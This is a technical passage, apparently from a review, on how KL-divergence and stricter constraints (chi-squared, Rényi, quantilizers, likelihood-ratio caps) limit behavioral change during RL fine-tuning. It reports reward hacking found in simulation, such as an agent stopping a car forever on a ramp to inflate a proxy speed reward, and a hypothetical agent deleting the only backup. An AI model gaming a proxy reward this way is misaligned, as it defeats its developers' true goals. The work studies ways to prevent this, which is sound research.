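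Laidlaw and colleagues add that the safe policy may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. If it learned from human drivers, its data may include no examples of a car already sliding toward the edge. One unusual action can lead to a state like this, and after that, staying close to the safe policy offers little protection.

The theory of *Trust Region Policy Optimization* limited the largest KL over all states because of this link between actions and later situations. It predicts a new policy's performance from the states that the old policy visited. The prediction goes wrong if the new policy visits different ones, and a limit on KL in every state controls how different they can be. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) writes the guarantee as

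J(new) ≥ L(new) − [2εγ/(1 − γ)²] · (maximum KL).

J is the true performance, L is the prediction, and ε is the largest amount by which a single action can change the expected total reward. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead rewards count. If γ is 0.99, the factor in brackets is 19,800ε, so a maximum KL of 0.001 nats guarantees only that the true performance is at most about 20ε below the prediction.

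The algorithm limited the average KL divergence instead of the maximum for practical reasons. According to *On-Policy Trust Region Policy Optimisation with Replay Buffers* (2019), the method's inventors considered the theoretical version impractical because it converged slowly and the maximum KL was hard to compute. Finding the maximum requires checking every state the agent might face, while the average can be estimated from states it has already visited.

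*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* later gave a performance guarantee that requires only a small average KL over the states the old policy visits. The average is enough because an agent that starts in the usual situations must act unusually in a familiar state before it can reach an unfamiliar one, and the average includes that first unusual action. What happens afterwards can be as bad as the rest of the task allows, so the guarantee still weakens as tasks get longer. It also depends on the square root of the KL, which is much larger than the KL when the KL is small.

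No such argument connects one user's prompt to another's, because someone can ask a model about a mushroom even if the model did nothing unusual when summarizing the news for someone else. For language models, the guarantee therefore needs the maximum KL over prompts, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states it that way. The paper's training method limits the average over a batch of prompts instead, again because the maximum is impractical. The method also measures KL from the previous version of the model, so many small updates could add up to a large divergence from the base model.

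Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the distributions of states, or of state-action pairs, that two policies visit, rather than comparing only their actions. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1, the average rewards of two policies differ by at most twice the total variation distance between their state-action distributions. The corresponding bound for differences in actions is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 100 when γ is 0.99. Realistic environments have too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimate the KL divergence from its scores.

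They tested both kinds of KL in four simulated environments with flawed proxy rewards. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and a controlled car can raise it by stopping forever on the ramp so that highway traffic never slows down. They divided each training run into ten stretches and labeled a stretch as reward hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the safe policy. The table gives the probability that a random stretch with reward hacking has a higher KL than a random stretch without it, where guessing would score 0.5.

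| Environment | KL between actions | KL between visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Traffic | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Blood glucose control | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Pandemic policy | 0.82 | 0.94 |

KL between actions predicted harm far better than guessing, but it was often larger for harmless changes in how the agent acted than for harmful changes in where it ended up.

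This mattered when the researchers used each KL as a penalty. At the best penalty strength, penalizing the KL over actions prevented reward hacking in the glucose and pandemic simulators, but the resulting policies were hardly better than the safe policy. Penalizing the KL over states and actions produced a clearly better policy in the glucose simulator, as did penalizing the KL over states alone in the pandemic simulator.

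Finding the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward, so the researchers also tried a rule that a developer could use in practice, which picks the strength at which the divergence drops most sharply. Under this rule, policies trained with the penalty on actions did worse than the safe policy in all four environments. Policies trained with either version of the new penalty did better than the safe policy in three. In the fourth, the glucose simulator, they did much worse than the safe policy but far better than policies trained with the penalty on actions.

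For a single response from a language model, the two approaches coincide. The state is the text so far, the same tokens always produce the same text, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that under these conditions the KL between distributions of visited states and actions equals the sum of the KLs at each step, with later steps discounted. The KL for a whole response therefore already accounts for how the model's earlier words affect what follows, which may help explain why the penalty has worked better for chatbots than for the agents in these experiments.

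The conditions fail when a model runs commands on a computer or talks with people, because the same message can get different replies and different commands can have the same effect. The KL of the text then includes changes in wording that make no practical difference. If slightly different phrasing adds 0.01 nats to each of 1,000 harmless commands, the total is 10 nats. If the new model always deletes the only backup, and the base model would have done so once in a thousand times, that adds 6.9 nats.

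## How well measured KL predicts behavioral change in trained models

The worst cases described so far are possible, but ordinary training may rarely produce them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured both KL and behavior in trained models. In some of them, KL predicted behavioral change well, even on prompts that were not included in the average.

### KL and forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward for some models, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to copy given answers, for others. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including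 ones for general knowledge and programming.

Both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but SFT damaged the old abilities far more. The damage correlated with KL measured only on prompts from the new task. For the language models, a quadratic function of KL explained 71 percent of the variance in forgetting.

In a cleaner test, the researchers taught a small image classifier to recognize items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. They counted any even digit as a correct label for an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. As KL increased, accuracy on clothing fell along the same curve for every training method, with an R² of 0.96. Changes in the network's weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.58.

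The researchers also calculated which correct labels were closest to the original classifier's outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they lowered the KL on purpose and forgetting fell as predicted.

These figures use KL(π0‖π), the opposite direction to the usual penalty. In the classifier, KL(π‖π0) did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, while total variation had an R² of 0.80.

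Shenfeld and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting point. Keeping only a model's passing responses gives the distribution with the smallest KL(π‖π0) of any that always passes. They prove that policy-gradient training reaches the closest such solution under idealized conditions, which neural networks don't fully meet. SFT can pull a model toward answers from any source, including a distribution far from the starting model's.

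The inequalities do not imply the result on forgetting, because none of them uses KL on chemistry questions to bound changes in programming. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that a penalty on narrow data also reduced emergent misalignment on general questions. But Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain the mechanism, and they did not test the largest models. They attribute the unexplained variation in the language models to measurement noise, partly because the errors average zero. This is weak evidence, because the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero.

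The experiments provide limited evidence about safety, for two reasons. Benchmark averages can reveal broad damage, but they would hardly change if a failure went from one response in a million to one in a thousand. The language-model runs also had no KL penalty, so training did not favor changes that raise KL only slightly. Goodhart's law suggests that KL could become a worse predictor of behavioral change when training penalizes it.

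### Similar KL, different behavior

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relation. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. For the two smaller models, they also estimated KL(π0‖π) from 100 examples. Each cell below gives that KL, then the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

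| Model and training task | SFT on the model's own correct answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
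| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. The rank correlation is only slightly higher, at 0.54, so the huge Countdown values don't explain why the correlation is low.

In every row, reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. Of the two kinds of SFT, however, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. KL predicted forgetting even less well across rows. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6. Estimates from 100 examples are noisy, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A developer who found that a KL of 4 was harmless for one task and training method could not assume the same for another.

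Chen and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without the KL penalty, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. They conclude that models forget less during reinforcement learning mainly because they train on their own current responses. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting across reinforcement learning methods in models that take both images and text. It attributes part of the problem to applying the penalty to the current task, when the KL on earlier tasks bounds the loss of performance on those tasks.

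A KL penalty can also fail to preserve accuracy even on the kind of task it covers. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics until its accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint with different strengths (β) of a penalty on KL from the checkpoint. Without a penalty, accuracy fell although the training reward kept rising. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A β of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving.

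Raising β shrank KL(π‖π0) much faster than KL(π0‖π). Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was dropping solution methods the checkpoint had used, a change that KL(π‖π0) barely penalizes. This matches the earlier calculation that dropping a behavior shown in 10 percent of responses produces a KL(π‖π0) of only 0.105 nats. As a remedy, they added one correct answer from the checkpoint to each group of training responses, which kept accuracy from falling.

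The strength of the KL penalty, β, also affects how much a model gains from safety training. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that safe refusals tend to be more confident than harmful answers, so they rewarded models for confident responses. With β at 0.0001, the trained model resisted 99.7 percent of attempts to get past its safety training, but its scores fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a programming one. With β at 0.001, it resisted 99.1 percent and kept its abilities. At 0.01, it resisted only 93.6 percent. The penalty therefore limited both wanted and unwanted changes. The paper reports β but not the resulting KL, so its results don't show what KL value separates these outcomes.

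Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning use very different amounts of KL to achieve similar optimization, so KL is most useful for comparing runs that share a model, task and training method.

### Estimating KL from samples

All these comparisons rely on estimates. The simplest estimator samples responses from the trained model and averages log(π/π0). A popular alternative, known as k3, averages

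r − 1 − log r, where r = π0/π.

Log r is never more than r − 1, so k3 is never negative. It is also unbiased, because r averages 1 over the trained model's responses when both models can produce the same responses. The two estimators give these values for a single sampled response to the mushroom question.

| Response | Trained model's probability | Log-ratio | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell from a description." | 0.60 | −0.154 | 0.013 |
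| "Probably, but check a guide." | 0.35 | 0.188 | 0.017 |
| "Yes, eat it." | 0.05 | 1.609 | 0.809 |

Weighted by the probabilities, both columns average 0.054 nats, the true KL. But if a sample of ten contains six of the first response and four of the second, the log-ratio average is −0.017, even though a KL divergence cannot be negative, and the k3 average is 0.014, about a quarter of the true value. A sample of ten has a 60 percent chance of missing "Yes, eat it". If "Yes, eat it" replaces one "Probably" in the sample, the estimates rise to 0.125 and 0.093.

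Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, confirmed in a small simulation that k3 is generally more accurate than the log-ratio average. But its low variance can be misleading when a rare output supplies most of the KL. The model that gives a one-in-a-trillion output 0.47 percent of the time has a KL of 0.1 nats, but a sample of 100 responses misses that output 62 percent of the time. Every response in such a sample has the same k3 value, 0.00001, so the estimate is 9,000 times too low and its apparent margin of error is zero. If the output appears, the estimate is at least 0.21. The estimator is unbiased only because these overestimates balance the more frequent underestimates.

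The estimate can fall much further below the true KL. Kwa and colleagues' model has a KL of 13.35 nats because 1 percent of the time it outputs a string that is very improbable under the reference model. A sample of 100 responses has a 37 percent chance of not including that string, in which case the k3 estimate would be 0.00005 nats.

Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position can give a better estimate than using only the sampled token. If the rare output begins with a single unusual token, the sum includes that token's probability even when no sample contains it. But the sum is computed only along the sampled texts. In the 13.35-nat example, most of the divergence arises after the string has begun, in text that 99 out of 100 samples don't contain.

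### Errors in training code

More samples don't correct a KL estimate if the software scores them with different probabilities from those it used to draw them. The trainer that Latif and colleagues used had this mismatch, as noted earlier. It sampled at temperature 0.7, kept only the most likely tokens that together had 95 percent of the probability, and estimated KL with k3.

If each answer to the mushroom question were a single token, these settings would remove "Yes, eat it" from the samples entirely. The k3 average would settle at 0.014 nats instead of 0.054, however many samples the trainer drew. A user who sampled without truncation would still get "Yes, eat it" one time in 20. In other cases, the estimate could be too high instead of too low.

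In this example the log-ratio average would settle at −0.046. An average that stays negative over a large sample is a sign that something is wrong with the sampling. Since k3 can't be negative, it hides this warning.

Tang and Munos describe an error in how many training programs apply the KL penalty. These programs add a sampled estimate of KL to the loss and differentiate it automatically. A change in the model's weights affects KL by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the model gives that response, but automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate accounts only for the effect on the log-ratio.

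For the log-ratio estimator, the resulting gradient averages

Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0.

The penalty then has no systematic effect at any β and only adds noise. In one of Tang and Munos's simulations, the KL rose during training that was supposed to minimize it.

Differentiating k3 does restrain the model, but its average gradient is that of KL(π0‖π). The difference is large for rare outputs, because KL(π0‖π) weights each output by how often the *base* model gives it. Suppose, as before, that a one-in-a-trillion output earns a bonus of 15β, and let it be a single token. Under the intended penalty, its optimal probability is about three in a million. Under the reversed one, training maximizes approximately

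15β·p + β·log(1 − p),

which gives p = 14/15, or 93 percent. The output's original rarity no longer matters. Training would still have to sample the output before it could reinforce it, and a correct estimate of KL(π‖π0) would then be about 25 nats. A wrong gradient therefore makes β a poor guide to how far the model has moved, but it doesn't prevent a developer from measuring the KL properly.

By contrast, the squared estimator, ½·(log(π/π0))², is biased as a measurement, averaging 0.078 instead of 0.054 in the mushroom example, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient for a single-token response. For longer responses, applying any of these losses to each token separately omits that token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. Treating the log-ratio as a negative reward for the whole response avoids both gradient errors, because the usual reinforcement learning gradient accounts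 for changes in what the model samples.

Tang and Munos say these errors may affect several widely used open-source projects, and that published descriptions of GRPO contain the k3 version. In their tests on language models, the correct gradient made a significant difference when the KL was large. Huang and colleagues blame their penalty's failure on the direction of KL(π‖π0), but their main runs differentiated k3, which acts on the opposite direction at each token. The wrong gradient can't fully explain the failure either, because they saw the same fall in accuracy with the squared estimator.

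### A moving reference model

A correct KL estimate can still mislead if the model it is measured from has also changed during training. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robots, illustrates this with normal distributions. Suppose each update shifts the mean by the same vector v and leaves the variance at 1 in every direction. Each new version has a KL of ‖v‖²/2 from the previous one, but after K updates the mean has moved by Kv, so the KL from the starting point is K²‖v‖²/2.

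If each of 100 updates has a measured KL of 0.001 nats, the readings add up to 0.1 nats. With these same readings, the true total KL would be 10 nats if the updates all went in the same direction, 0.1 nats if they were at right angles to one another, and zero if they cancelled out. Lu and colleagues use this example to illustrate how local and global limits differ, not to predict what any particular algorithm will do.

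The factor K² agrees with Pinsker's inequality. If each update can change an event's probability by up to 2.2 percentage points, K updates can change it by up to K times as much, and by the inequality, a change that large requires at least K² times the KL. But the total KL can grow by more than a factor of K². About 70 updates of 0.001 nats each are enough to make a one-in-a-trillion output certain, at a KL of 27.6 nats from the original model, while the formula for the normal distribution would give 4.9 nats.

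Moving references are common. Some algorithms limit how far each update moves the model from its previous version, and a company that compares each release only with the last one also uses a moving reference, over a longer period. Huang and colleagues measured KL from their best checkpoint because penalizing divergence from the original model made performance deteriorate rapidly. Their full method can also replace the reference with the current model at regular intervals. Each replacement resets the measured KL to zero, although the model is still just as far from the original.

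## Constraints that bound rare and extreme changes better

Even when KL divergence is small, accurately estimated, and measured from the right model, a rare output can become common. Stricter constraints limit this much more tightly because they penalize large likelihood ratios between the same two models more heavily.

### One event under three constraints

The simplest constraint caps the likelihood ratio at c, so that no response becomes more than c times as likely as it was under the base model. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses in it, so the event also becomes at most c times as likely. In the earlier example of an event that the base model produces once in a trillion responses, a cap of 10 keeps the probability at or below ten in a trillion.

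Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design with such a cap, called a quantilizer, as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction. If that fraction is 10 percent, each action either becomes ten times as likely or drops out. The average harm that the score doesn't measure can therefore be at most ten times what it is under the base distribution, provided that no action's harm is negative.

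Taylor also proved that no strategy with this guarantee earns a higher expected score. A guarantee that covers every possible harm requires a cap on how much any action's probability can rise, because all of the harm might come from the action whose probability rose most. Under that cap, an agent maximizes its expected score by raising the probabilities of the top-scoring actions to the limit.

Chi-squared divergence limits the likelihood ratio L = π/π0 less directly. For one prompt it is

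χ²(π‖π0) = E₀[(L − 1)²],

where E₀ averages over the base model's responses. Let an event have probability q under the base model and p under the trained model, and let I equal 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Since L averages 1 under the base model,

p − q = E₀[(L − 1)(I − q)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (I − q)² is q(1 − q), so

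p − q ≤ √(χ² · q(1 − q)).

A model that rescales only the probabilities of the event and its complement reaches this limit exactly. The KL limit calculated earlier from the two-outcome formula is much higher.

| Constraint | Highest possible probability of the event | Expected occurrences in a billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared at most 0.1 | 3.2 in 10 million | 316 |
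| KL at most 0.1 nats | 0.47% | 4.7 million |

Chi-squared still allows the event to become 316,000 times as frequent, so it is a compromise between the other two. None of the three does much to keep a rare behavior from disappearing. For example, removing a warning that the base model gives in one response in a thousand requires a chi-squared of only 0.001, about the same as the KL, and a cap of 1.001 would also permit it.

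### Equal numbers are not equal budgets

The table compares a chi-squared limit of 0.1 with a KL limit of 0.1, but the chi-squared limit allows less ordinary change. When a small change affects only common responses, chi-squared is about twice the KL. For example, lowering a refusal rate from 60 to 50 percent gives a chi-squared of 0.042 and a KL of 0.020. The gap is much larger for rare outputs. The model that produces the one-in-a-trillion event 0.47 percent of the time has a KL of 0.1 nats and a chi-squared of 22 million.

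Mroueh bounds several divergences for the same best-of-n policy. With n = 100, the KL is at most 3.6 nats and the chi-squared at most 49. Best-of-100 also caps the likelihood ratio at 100, because it can return a given output only if at least one of the 100 samples is that output. The one-in-a-trillion event can therefore occur at most once in ten billion responses, although the KL alone would be consistent with a rate above 10 percent. The same KL is thus much stronger evidence that rare events will stay rare when it comes from best-of-n sampling than when it comes from reinforcement learning.

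A fairer comparison sets each budget to allow the same useful change. Suppose a score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the base model. The table gives the smallest budget that allows a given rise in the mean score, and the highest probability that the one-in-a-trillion event could reach within that budget.

| Constraint | Budget for a rise of 0.32σ | Highest probability of the event | Budget for a rise of 1σ | Highest probability of the event |
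|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 nats | 0.24% | 0.5 nats | 2.2% |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 3.2 in 10 million | 1.2 | 1.1 in a million |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 1.22 | 1.2 in a trillion | 2.6 | 2.6 in a trillion |

At equal usefulness, chi-squared lowers the limit on the rare event by a factor of thousands, and a cap lowers it by a factor of billions, so the advantage in the first table does not come from the units.

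### Average scores without light tails

The same inequality limits average scores. Replacing the event with a score s, whose mean under the base model is m, gives

|change in mean| = |E₀[(L − 1)(s − m)]| ≤ √(χ² · Var₀(s)).

The score only needs a finite variance under the base model. This is a much weaker requirement than the one for KL, where the average of an exponential function of the score had to be finite.

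The power law t⁻³ from the catastrophic Goodhart examples has a standard deviation of 0.87, so at a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 the mean can rise by at most 0.27. As the exploit in those examples became rarer, the KL divergence fell toward zero, but the chi-squared divergence rose from 10,000 to 100 million.

A limit on chi-squared divergence bounds the increase in mean score if and only if the score has finite variance under the original model. For example, if the probability of a score above t falls as t^(−1.5), the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and a new model can raise the mean by an arbitrarily large amount while its chi-squared divergence from the original stays near zero. A cap on the likelihood ratio still works in this case. If scores are never negative and no output can become more than c times as likely as it was under the original model, the mean score can be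 at most c times its original value.

### Errors in a learned reward

For a learned reward, this bound matters most when applied to the errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that chi-squared measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the base model's responses carries over to the trained model's. (They are a different group from the authors of *ARMOR*.) In simplified form, if e is the error on a response,

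E[|e|] ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E₀[e²]),

where the left side averages over the trained model's responses.

In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion response overrated by 1,000 points, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats let the average reward inflate by up to 6.8 points. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to 0.1 instead caps the response's probability at about one in 100,000 and the inflation at about 0.01 points.

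Huang and colleagues build this into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the optimal model to get β·log L as the score the model implicitly gives a response, then adjusts the model until these scores predict people's choices. Their version, χPO, replaces log L with L + log L, which corresponds to penalizing half the chi-squared plus the KL. They keep the KL term because the optimum under chi-squared alone can give some responses probability zero, and then the formula cannot be inverted.

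The extra L keeps the likelihood ratio from growing exponentially with the score. If scores span a range R, the optimal model under the combined penalty makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). In the earlier example, a bonus of 30β made a one-in-a-trillion output 91 percent likely under the KL penalty. Under the combined penalty, the same bonus raises its probability to only about 28 in a trillion.

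Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example of four possible responses, which the table shows for 1,000 comparisons. By chance, the data include neither rare response, and the fitted reward model confuses the two.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
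| Other | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.05, the optimal model under the KL penalty gives the rare bad response 96 percent of the time, and the true average reward falls from the base model's 0.25 to 0.02. The optimal model under the combined penalty gives the reliable response more than 99 percent of the time, and its true average reward is 0.497. Part of this gap comes from using the same β for penalties of different strength. With β near 0.15, the average reward under the KL penalty is 0.47, so tuning β carefully recovers most of the loss. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no choice of β makes DPO work well.

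Their main theorem shows that a model trained with χPO is nearly as good as any alternative that the data cover well, even if the data cover other models poorly. Methods like DPO may need enough comparisons to cover every model that training could select. The theorem assumes that scores are bounded and that the network can represent the optimal model. Its guarantee also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which comes from the standard model of human choices.

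### Rényi divergence and heavy-tailed rewards

Rényi divergence provides a range of constraints between KL and a cap. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π‖π0) = log E₀[L^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α approaches infinity. At a divergence of 0.1, the probability of the one-in-a-trillion event can rise to about 3 in 10 million at order 2, 8 in 10 billion at order 4, and 16 in a trillion at order 10.

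*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives the model with the highest average reward under a Rényi cap. Unless the cap is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the optimal likelihood ratio is proportional to

(U − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for scores U above a threshold t, and zero below it.

The ratio grows linearly with the score at order 2 and as a square root at order 3, whereas it grows exponentially under KL.

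The paper also proves that the reward gain is finite when the base model's scores are sub-Weibull. This means that the probability of a score at least t away from zero falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, for some positive K and θ. Any θ below 1 allows heavy tails, but power laws fall too slowly to qualify for any θ. If C is the scale of the scores, the gain is at most

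C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where the constant c depends on α and θ.

This bound rules out unlimited gains, but it does not guarantee that a small divergence means a small gain. At order 2 with θ = 0.5, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 335C when the divergence is zero and 343C when it is 0.1. The bound is large even at zero divergence, where the true gain is zero, because the proof limits the average absolute distance of scores from their original mean, which is positive even if training changes nothing.

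The Cauchy–Schwarz bound fills this gap for orders of 2 and above. Sub-Weibull scores have finite variance, so at an order-2 divergence of 0.1 the mean can change by at most 0.32 standard deviations. This limit does shrink to zero as the divergence shrinks to zero.

### Training with heavy-tailed rewards

The same paper compares penalties in actual training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on dialogue, then trained it with GRPO against a proxy reward model with half a billion parameters. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results on held-out prompts.

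They made the proxy's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. With the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The order of the responses stays the same, but a few extreme scores dominate the average.

With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the judged reward rose and then collapsed. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the two rewards moved together more consistently. In a second test, which trained a model to attack a reward model with odd token sequences, the judged reward eventually fell under the KL penalty but leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4.

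These results provide little evidence about small KL. The judged reward improved at moderate divergence before it collapsed, and the paper's discussion does not specify the KL at which the decline began. This is ordinary over-optimization, not the failure near zero KL that the catastrophic Goodhart theorems describe. The software also dropped the least likely tokens during sampling, so a one-in-a-trillion output would hardly ever have appeared in training.

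The comparison between penalties is also uneven because the researchers set β to 1 for every order. For any given model, Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the same β restrains the model at least as much at higher orders. A larger β might have prevented the collapse under KL too. A convincing test would compare the judged reward at equal levels of useful improvement. The researchers also added heavy-tailed noise to the reward and got stable results with orders from 2 to 10, but they did not include a KL run for comparison.

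### What a strict constraint costs

A constraint that treats all rare outputs alike also limits the good ones. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A cap of 10 on the probability ratio limits the trained model to a success rate of 1 percent, a chi-squared of 0.1 limits it to 1.1 percent, and a KL of 0.1 nats limits it to 3.7 percent. *Chasing the Tail*, a paper on reward modeling, reports that the highest-scoring responses are rare under the base model, so a tight constraint would keep many of them rare.

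Loosening the constraints restores the benefit, and chi-squared and the cap still limit very rare events. To solve that problem every time, a model needs a KL of 6.9 nats, a chi-squared of 999 or a cap of 1,000. At that KL limit, the probability of the one-in-a-trillion event could reach 27 percent, compared with 1 in 32,000 under the chi-squared limit and 1 in a billion under the cap. A generous cap is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who wants large improvements but fears outputs that the base model almost never gives.

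A cap on whole responses can also rule out harmless changes in wording, and this problem is harder to avoid. A model with a KL of 10 nats from the base model typically makes its responses about 22,000 times as likely as the base model did, often just through many small changes of style. A cap of 1,000 would rule out most of these responses. Applying the cap to each token instead would make it much weaker, because 290 tokens that are each 1.1 times as likely make the whole response about a trillion times as likely.

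The same multiplication affects agents. A quantilizer that can make each action up to 10 times more likely could make a one-in-a-trillion sequence of 12 actions certain. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent. An agent's actions can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. A constraint on the states it visits, such as Laidlaw and colleagues', addresses this problem, which a per-action cap does not.

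All of these guarantees are relative to the base model. If it answers some requests harmfully 3 percent of the time, a cap of 10 allows up to 30 percent. *When to use quantilization* defends relying on the base model by arguing that people who write a reward may forget some failures, though they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. But a base model that imitates those people may make mistakes they never would. Fixing that requires a different base model, such as the pessimistic imitator, as well as a stricter constraint.

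### Constraining each prompt

A stricter divergence can lose most of its protection if it is limited only on average over prompts. The guarantee for Rényi divergence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* requires a limit on every prompt, but the penalty used in training averages over prompts. Making the one-in-a-trillion event certain on one prompt takes a Rényi divergence of 27.6 at every order, the same as its KL. An average limit of 0.1 therefore allows this on one prompt in 276. The event could then make up 0.36 percent of all responses, almost as much as the 0.47 percent possible under KL.

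Averaging chi-squared itself avoids this, because the same change on a single prompt has a chi-squared of about a trillion. But it still allows less extreme changes to concentrate on a few prompts. If the average is 0.1, one prompt in 10,000 can have a chi-squared of 1,000, which is enough to make a response that had a probability of one in a thousand certain on that prompt.

Limiting the divergence on each prompt prevents such concentration, even where it would be useful. Suppose a normally distributed score can improve on only one prompt in a hundred. An average KL budget of 0.1 nats lets training use 10 nats on those prompts and raise their mean score by 4.5 standard deviations. A limit of 0.1 nats on every prompt allows a tenth of that increase. A developer could set looser limits for the task being trained and tighter ones for sensitive subjects, but would need to know which prompts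 belong to which group.

Widening the prompt set is easier because measuring divergence requires no reward or human labels. A developer can also give dangerous subjects more weight than they have in ordinary use. With an average KL of 0.001 nats, raising requests about weapons from 0.01 to 1 percent of the set lowers the highest possible KL on them from 10 nats to 0.1. However, the constraint still doesn't limit the KL on kinds of prompts that nobody thought to include.

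A developer also can't confirm that a strict constraint holds by sampling responses alone, because an event that the sample misses can account for almost all of the chi-squared divergence, as it can for KL. For rare events, a constraint is more dependable if the method of producing responses enforces it, as best-of-n sampling does.

A developer could enforce a cap in a similar way on every prompt that users send. After the trained model writes a response, the software computes its likelihood ratio L. If L is above c, the software keeps the response only with probability c/L, and otherwise replaces it with a response from the base model. No response can then be more than c + 1 times as likely as under the base model, even on a prompt that nobody anticipated. This requires running two models, and the software will replace most of the trained model's responses if training has changed its style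 much.
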